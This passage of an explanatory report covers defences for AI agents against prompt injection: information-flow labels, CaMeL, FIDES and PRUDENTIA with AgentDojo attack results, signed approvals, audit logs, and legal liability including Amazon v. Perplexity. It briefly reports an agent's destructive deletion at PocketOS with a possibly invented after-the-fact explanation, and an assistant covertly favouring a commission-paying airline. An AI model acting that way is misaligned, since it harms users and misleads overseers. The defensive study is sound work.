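Suppose Ana lets the assistant read an email from her sister about the trip and fill in a travel agency's web form. The assistant copies the email into a box marked "special requests". One check finds that the assistant may read the email, and another finds that it may submit the form, but neither detects that the text in the form came from private mail. ceLLMate states that its system doesn't track where such text came from.

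Information-flow control does. It attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along whenever software derives something new from it. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the data came only from trusted sources. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

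$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. A message that combines her sister's email with the airline's confirmation may therefore go to Ana alone, because she is the only person entitled to read both.

Here is how the labels change during the assistant's work:

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on everything the model has read |
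|---|---|---|
| Ana types her request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The assistant reads her sister's email | Untrusted; Ana and her sister | Untrusted; Ana and her sister |
| It opens the agency's form | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; Ana and her sister |
| It tries to submit the form | Text from the model inherits the label on the right | Untrusted; Ana and her sister |

Before the last step, the enforcement point applies two tests. The first is whether everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it, and the agency isn't. The second is whether the decision to submit the form was based only on trusted material, and it wasn't, because the model had already read the email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires an action that sends data out to pass at least one of these tests. Submitting the form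 fails both, so the software blocks it or asks Ana.

The second test lets Ana share her own secrets. If she had typed "send my sister's email to the agency", and the assistant had arranged to send it before reading it, the decision would have come from her.

The labels also block harmless forms. Nobody can tell exactly which texts influenced a model's answer, so the safe assumption is that everything it read did. Once the assistant has read the email, even a form containing only Ana's name carries the email's label. A useful system has to keep the planning model from reading private or untrusted text unless necessary.

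### CaMeL: fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model that can't call tools. For Ana, the program might be:

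```python
mail = search_mail("booking confirmation")
ref  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the booking reference?", mail)
submit_form("itinerary-service", reference=ref)
```

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a fourth line, because the planning model has already written the program and never reads the email. It might still lead the quarantined model to return something other than the booking reference, such as a private passage from the same message. To prevent that text from being sent out, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before every call. Because `ref` came from Ana's mail, the call fails unless the policy lets the itinerary service read it.

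The separation makes CaMeL rigid. Kolluri and colleagues note that its plan can't depend on what the tools return. If Ana wrote "do whatever the airline's email asks", the planning model would have to write the program without access to the airline's request.

### FIDES: looking only when necessary

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner keep making decisions as results arrive. It replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planner can pass that name to a tool or to a quarantined model without reading the text. If the planner needs the text itself, it can open the variable, but it then takes on the variable's label and loses access to actions that require trust.

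A narrower option is to let the planner see a small part of the answer. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether the user's sister will be in Lisbon on a particular weekend. The quarantined model reads the sister's email, and the software restricts its answer to "yes" or "no". That answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. A malicious email could still produce the wrong answer.

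Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, because the planner sometimes opened the variables anyway, and adding the label checks reduced it to zero. The checks also stopped a good deal of ordinary work:

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
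|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. The travel policy already let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled them. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These scores are from 2025 and are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how a current model would perform with it.

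FIDES restricts the data that tools receive, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Better models won't remove this limit on the guarantee. If the assistant books a hotel only when her sister's email says the spare room is taken, the booking reveals something about the email even though the hotel received no text from it.

### PRUDENTIA: planning to need fewer approvals

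Kolluri and colleagues argue that FIDES should be compared with an agent that asks before every consequential action, so they count approval requests as well as completed tasks. Comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is a little unfair, because few people would let such an agent send money unsupervised.

PRUDENTIA adds planning to FIDES. It shows the model the data labels and which tools will refuse untrusted data, so the model can choose steps that avoid a refusal. The model must also justify opening a variable before doing so. If it needs to follow the contents of an email, it can ask the user to endorse the email, which marks the text as trusted. For an email that lists ten tasks, this takes one question instead of the ten needed to approve each task separately.

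With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the average results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Approval requests in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every ten or eleven tasks it completed, and FIDES about one for every two. PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES, though it also completed a few more tasks.

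No attack succeeded, but this follows from Kolluri and colleagues' assumptions that the labels were correct and that a person would refuse any harmful action they were asked to approve. The experiments on permission prompts found that people are much less reliable than that. Mistakes are more serious with endorsement, because somebody who endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction has approved whatever the agent then does based on it.

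In a separate test on imitation websites, attackers' text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. PRUDENTIA resisted every attack and needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for such a system because an agent can post a prewritten comment or vote for a post without reading what other people wrote.

The planning makes tasks slower and more expensive. On the travel tasks, GPT-4o cost 1.1 cents a task with label checks alone, 3.3 cents with FIDES and 6.3 cents with PRUDENTIA. The average number of turns for o4-mini on these tasks rose from 6.5 to 8.0 with FIDES and 12.3 with PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce either the expense or the number of turns. Five extra cents would hardly matter to Ana on a €389 ticket, but they might matter to a company that runs millions of small tasks.

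### Whether labels make agents too rigid

The most common complaint about information-flow control is that it stops agents from doing useful work. The newest results suggest that this loss of usefulness is now modest for some jobs but still large for others.

*Flowsh* (November 2026) applies labels to shell commands, which are hard to check because one command can touch many files. When someone was available to answer its approval requests, the agent completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. When the approver refused every request, it completed 58.8% and 61.8%. So compared with a supervised agent, an unattended one could still do most of the command-line work but completed about a third fewer knowledge tasks.

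*Flowsh* also made better use of the approver's attention. In 39 of 45 runs in which an attack reached the model, its first request concerned the attack rather than a harmless earlier step. It made an average of 1.2 requests before the approver stopped the attack, compared with 3.5 for a standard sandbox. Careful labelling accounts for much of this. On completed Terminal-Bench tasks, a naive version that spread labels more widely had 33 refusals per task, compared with about two for *Flowsh*.

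Another answer is to help the agent recover from a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an organisation's registered approval rules and prerequisites to work out which permitted steps would allow a blocked action. Ana's assistant might learn that it could submit the form after removing her sister's email, or after Ana agreed to share it. Because the monitor finds these steps, the model doesn't have to guess and try again.

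Michael and Roesner point out one source of inflexibility in CaMeL and FIDES, which is that their built-in policies are the same for every user. Ana may be happy for a travel agency to have her passport number, while another user would never allow it. PRUDENTIA lets each user override a decision, but nobody has yet extended CaMeL to do this.

### Limits on sequences and budgets

Labels don't prevent every case where permitted actions add up to something the user didn't intend. In an example from Meng and colleagues, an agent allowed to check out a basket worth less than $50 can check out two $49 baskets without breaking the rule. Their extension can count matching requests and block the second, so Ana could allow only one purchase of up to €400.

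A counter works only for the purchases that pass through it. If the assistant buys one ticket in the browser and another through a tool call, the browser extension and the app each count one purchase. The two would have to share a record, or the limit would have to be enforced by something that handles both purchases, such as the company that issued her card. The issuer can't tell whether a flight goes to Lisbon, but it can easily add up the amounts charged.

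Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that look at more than one call. Bounded Agents keeps a session record and a budget, and rejects actions that would complete a forbidden combination. Its guarantee assumes someone has listed the right restrictions and the system decides on actions one at a time. ToolFence checks both the budget and where sensitive arguments came from. SEAgent looks for suspicious patterns in a graph of the agents' interactions. None of these methods can connect an action to an earlier one the monitor never observed.

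Small disclosures can also add up. A policy might let the assistant pass yes-or-no answers about Ana's mail to a website because each one reveals very little. But *n* answers can distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, so 30 are enough to convey a nine-digit passport number. Costa and colleagues tested policies that evaluate each action by its current labels, although they say that FIDES could also check the whole history. A sound policy would limit the number of such answers, much as it limits spending.

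Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main remaining gaps, along with enforcement while the agent runs. These limits are hard to set partly because someone has to think of the bad combinations beforehand. A spending total is easy to state, but it is much harder to list every set of harmless facts that a stranger could combine to work out when Ana's home will be empty.

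### Wrong labels

An information-flow system enforces its labels even when they are wrong. If a mail tool marks a stranger's message as trusted, the planner may read the message and act on it, and every later check will pass. The published tests barely cover such labeling errors. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gave FIDES nearly ideal labels, but it required knowing where the attacks would appear, which no one knows in advance for a real mailbox.

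The safest approach is to treat outside text as untrusted by default and have software derive other labels from facts it can verify. A mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, and the addresses on a message give a reasonable first list of who may read it. That list will sometimes be too strict, because Ana's sister may have sent her something that the sister would gladly have told the airline. An overly cautious agent asks more questions and finishes fewer tasks, but that is better than sending the email to a stranger.

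Authenticating a message's sender also doesn't establish that its contents are trustworthy. A message may really come from a user's sister and still contain a paragraph that the sister copied from a fraudulent website.

### Routes around the check

No single position in the first table covers everything. A container can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one, and a browser extension can't monitor what other programs on the same computer send. Data can also lose its label when it moves between systems. If the assistant saves the sister's email to a file and a different tool opens it, the label is kept only if both tools support labels.

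The natural remedy is to combine checks and close the other routes. For Ana, a container could block all network access except through a proxy and a controlled browser. The app would track labels, the browser extension would check the total, and the airline would verify the token. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues for using CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail will let a plausible email through even if it contains a private document, while CaMeL can take into account where the text came from.

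Combined checks must identify the protected resource in the same way. At PocketOS, the agent wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only the staging environment. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies an operation's actual target before deciding whether to allow it, then checks again at the moment of use that the operation will reach that target. Such a check could have shown that the volume was live if someone had recorded which volumes were live.

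### Enforcement code without a proof

An enforcement point is software, so it can have bugs. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems they surveyed has enforcement code that has been proven correct. The designs of two of them, f-secure and FORGE, have been formally analyzed, but nobody has verified their implementations. Kolluri and colleagues observe that although f-secure has a proof of security, its practical version still lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

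The same caution applies to FIDES because its proof covers an idealised planning loop in which tools label their data correctly. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because the functions that applications supply to it could call a language model.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python, such as values whose type can change while the program runs, also make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse, and suggests that these features prevent strong guarantees about information flow. *CaMeLoT* responds by adding temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. The check could reject a plan that buys a ticket before Ana has approved the price, but it would still rely on the interpreter to carry out accepted plans faithfully.

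Enforcement code without a formal proof is still a much smaller risk than relying on the model alone. The code that compares two labels or adds up purchases is short, and engineers can test it on cases chosen to break it. The Lean proofs for Cedar and LEANGUARD show that formal verification is feasible for the part that evaluates rules. The surrounding code is harder to verify, because one overlooked route through the browser, the container software or the tools that assign labels can bypass a correct decision.

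## Proving what was approved, and who is liable

When a check fails, or an action takes a route around it, somebody has to work out afterwards what happened. Suppose Ana finds a non-refundable €420 ticket on her card statement and says she never agreed to it. The airline's log has this entry:

```text
2026-12-07T10:14:05Z  user=ana  action=buy_ticket  to=LIS  total_eur=420.00  result=ok
```

The entry is accurate but nearly useless, because it would look the same whether Ana bought the ticket herself, she approved the higher price, the assistant bought the ticket without asking, or a planted instruction misled the assistant. Logs usually look like this when an agent acts with its user's own login.

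### A record that could settle the dispute

| Question | Evidence | Who is best placed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| What had Ana granted? | The terms of the grant, when she gave it and any later changes | The app or the authorization server |
| Which agent acted? | An identifier for her copy of the assistant, and the chain of grants back to her | The authorization server and the airline |
| What exactly did she approve? | The flight, date and total price, and the text of the prompt she saw | The component that collects approvals |
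| What did the agent request? | The call, its arguments and the decision to allow it | The enforcement point |
| What happened? | The ticket, the final charge and any refund | The airline and the card issuer |

Comparing the rows shows where the fault occurred. If Ana approved €389 and the assistant requested €420, the enforcement point should have refused the request. If the assistant requested €389 and the airline charged €420, her dispute is with the airline. If she approved €420, she probably has no case unless the prompt misled her.

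The agent's name alone doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the purchase. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that some agents exist for only seconds, so responsibility has to trace back to whoever gave the agent its task. The model's name helps even less, because Zhou and Zhang note that tasks sharing a model can have different identities and grants.

A complete chain of grants also exposes who deals with whom. None of the designs that Zagidulin and Caballero compare hides the parties in a chain from the service that checks it. They suggest using a fresh identifier for each delegation and keeping the real names elsewhere for auditors to look up.

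A company facing a complaint may be tempted to edit its log. A common safeguard is to store with each entry *e<sub>i</sub>* a hash that also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Changing one entry then changes every later hash. The company could still recompute the whole series, so somebody else, such as Ana's card issuer, needs a copy of a recent hash. The method also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

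### What organisations can trace today

Few organisations seem able to produce such a record. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey also found that 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

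These are managers' opinions of their own organisations, and nobody tested whether the 49% could reconstruct a particular purchase. The true share could well be lower, since the same people answered the vaguer question much more positively.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports a more basic problem, based on an earlier survey with 228 online responses from January 2026. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It had an interest in alarming answers, so the exact share deserves some caution.

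### Approvals that cover one operation

A log entry that reads "approved: yes" doesn't help much if the app can attach it to a different purchase. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol in which each approval covers one exact operation and the agent never holds the credential. A separate component, the custodian, stores it. For Ana's ticket, the protocol would work roughly like this:

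1. The assistant proposes an operation *o* in a standard form, such as buying a particular flight for €389 with her card.
2. The custodian supplies a fresh value *r*, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
3. Ana reviews the operation on her own device and approves it with an authenticator such as a passkey. The device signs *H(o)*, a hash of the operation, together with *r*. It also sends the custodian a key that unlocks the stored credential.
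4. The custodian checks the signature and the operation, makes the purchase and returns only the result to the assistant.

If the assistant changes the price to €420 after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the custodian refuses the purchase. A planted instruction can make the assistant propose a bad purchase, but it can't make the assistant leak the card credential, because the assistant never has it. A thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't use it, because the unlocking key comes from Ana's authenticator.

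Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol has six of them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection against an attacker who reads the custodian's memory while it is using the credential, requires special hardware. They also rate ten other approaches and find that none fully ties an approval to one operation. However, they chose the criteria themselves and caution that the ratings aren't a general ranking.

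The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time Ana spends reading. If it required her approval for every search of her mailbox, she would soon approve requests without looking, as people do with other frequent prompts. Yu and colleagues allow another agent to approve requests instead. Ana then has less to read, but the signature proves only that the other agent agreed.

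### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed approvals to shopping. Its first version had three kinds of signed record, called mandates:

- An intent mandate states what the user wants and the limits, such as a price and a deadline.
- A cart mandate states the exact items and the total price.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the issuer that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

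If Ana is at her phone when the assistant finds the €389 ticket, she signs the cart. If she has asked it to buy when the fare drops below €400, she signs only the intent mandate in advance, and the assistant completes the purchase without her. A later dispute would then be about whether the ticket fits her terms, which is easy to decide for the price but hard for a phrase such as "at a reasonable hour".

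More than 60 organisations backed the protocol at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. This is weak evidence of adoption, because a company can endorse a payment protocol long before its customers can use it.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that somebody used Ana's key to sign particular data. It doesn't prove that she was holding the phone, that she read the terms, or that she understood that "light fare" meant no suitcase. She may not even have seen the terms she signed, because malicious software on her phone could display €389 while she signs for €420. Yu and colleagues exclude compromised devices from their guarantees.

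European banks already use something similar. EU payment rules generally require the code that confirms an online payment to be specific to the amount and the recipient. Yu and colleagues count this among the closest precedents for their design, but note that it assumes the customer uses a trusted app directly rather than through an autonomous agent.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that somebody used a card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Ana's bank would therefore have good reason to want her signed mandate, and Ana to want the text of the prompt.

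### Authority in the law of agency

The law had rules for people who act on behalf of others long before software existed. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarises the US common law on this subject. It isn't binding, but US courts often follow it. Three of its doctrines would matter if Ana had hired a human travel agent.

An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. Ana's travel agent has actual authority to buy the €389 ticket but not the €420 one. Its authority to buy a €395 ticket with no luggage allowance is arguable, because she never mentioned a suitcase.

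Under apparent authority, Ana can be bound to a purchase above her private limit if the airline reasonably believes the agent may buy the ticket and that belief traces back to something she said or did. The agent's own claim to represent her isn't enough. Ana therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to put the €400 limit in a token that the airline reads, because an airline that has seen the limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed she would pay more.

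Ratification is approval given after the act. If Ana learns that the ticket cost €420 and decides to fly on it, she ratifies the purchase, and the law treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. The agent still exceeded its authority when it bought the ticket, so a good record needs the dates of both the purchase and her acceptance. She generally isn't bound if she ratified the purchase without knowing the material facts, such as the price.

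### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

These doctrines don't apply directly to Ana's assistant. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for the principal, and an official comment states that a computer program can't be an agent and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it. An assistant has no legal duties or money of its own, and the question of what it "reasonably believed" may have no answer.

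Treating the assistant as an instrument could leave Ana worse off, because if it overspends, the airline can argue that she placed the order herself. If a human agent overspent, she could argue that he lacked authority. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software on both sides can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Ana's best argument may then be that the airline knew, or should have known, that the order broke her terms.

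However, the company that runs the assistant is a legal person and could be Ana's agent if it agreed to act for her under her control. It would then owe her duties of loyalty and care. Companies will probably try to exclude this in their terms of service.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that agency law and the economics of delegation are most useful for identifying problems. An AI agent knows things its user doesn't, has discretion over how to do the job, and may serve somebody else's interests. For example, Ana's assistant might favour an airline that pays the assistant's developer a commission, and she would have trouble noticing, as she would with a human agent.

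Kolt thinks the usual remedies transfer less well to AI agents. A principal can offer a human agent a bonus, watch the work, or sue. An AI agent has no use for a bonus and nothing to lose in a lawsuit, and it may act too fast and too often for anyone to watch. Its decisions can be impossible to interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure built on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means agents should take account of people other than their users. Records like those in the first table would help with visibility, but they can document only what an agent did, not why. The reason it gives afterwards may be invented, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

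### User, deployer, developer or tool provider

If the loss doesn't stay with Ana, it could fall on the company that deployed the assistant, the developer of the model or app, or the provider of a tool. Who is liable varies by country and by the kind of harm.

The clearest precedent is for holding deployers liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's chatbot rather than a buyer's, so it would help Ana more if the airline's assistant misquoted a fare than if her own assistant misread one.

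Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute who was at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive also covers component makers, so a tool provider might be liable if the developer built the provider's faulty tool into the assistant. The provider's liability is less clear if Ana connected the tool herself.

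The directive wouldn't help with her €420 ticket, though, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial losses. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or ordinary negligence law even if it were in Europe.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that "the vendor is never the answer" because the organisation that switches on an agent is responsible for what it does. This is a sensible rule for managers because it discourages them from waiting for somebody else to take responsibility, but it is too strong as a statement of law, at least in the EU. Nandakumara also recommends that the business leader who approved an agent's use be responsible for the outcome, and says that regulators in Britain and Australia already expect financial firms to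 name a person accountable for AI.

### When the service objects: Amazon v. Perplexity

The airline has so far been willing to deal with Ana's assistant, but Amazon was unwilling to deal with one made by the AI company Perplexity, and sued. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the store, and objected again afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Comet had signalled when it was active, but Perplexity chose not to have the browser do this.

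Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that a customer can't give away access that belongs to Amazon. Amazon said that "Perplexity is not allowed to go where it has been expressly told it cannot" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the threat of legal action bullying. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity also claimed Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling.

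On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization whether or not the users had given permission. The judge relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept using its site after a formal demand to stop. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

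At the hearing in June, Eric Tung, one of the appeal judges, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. The court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the person entering Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own machine, and that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. The court did not consider this enough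 to count as Perplexity entering Amazon's servers.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. It found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and thought an order would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The court decided who was accessing the computers, so it didn't have to decide whether a user's permission overrides a seller's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court expressly left open other kinds of claim, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an assistant that runs in a remote browser on its developer's servers, because the developer's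 own computers would then be contacting the shop.

In comments below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might bring claims against its own customers if Perplexity isn't the one accessing the site. He says people can't be expected to check every website's terms before they visit, but he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that services need some power to turn away hostile visitors.

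Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August decision, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, relying on contract law rather than hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August decision depended heavily on how Comet works, so proof that the court had the facts wrong could reopen the question.

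Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent breached terms they had agreed to. Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should identify itself and respect their decisions, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

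Ana's airline could take the same position. The US airlines' trade association filed a brief in the Perplexity case, so the industry is following the issue. If the airline's terms ban assistants, Ana may be the one who breaks them, even in the western United States, where the August decision applies.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to hide their agents. If an assistant identifies itself, the airline gets the log entry Ana would need to contest the €420 charge, but it can also easily block the assistant. Services that want accurate records will probably have to allow at least some agents that identify themselves.
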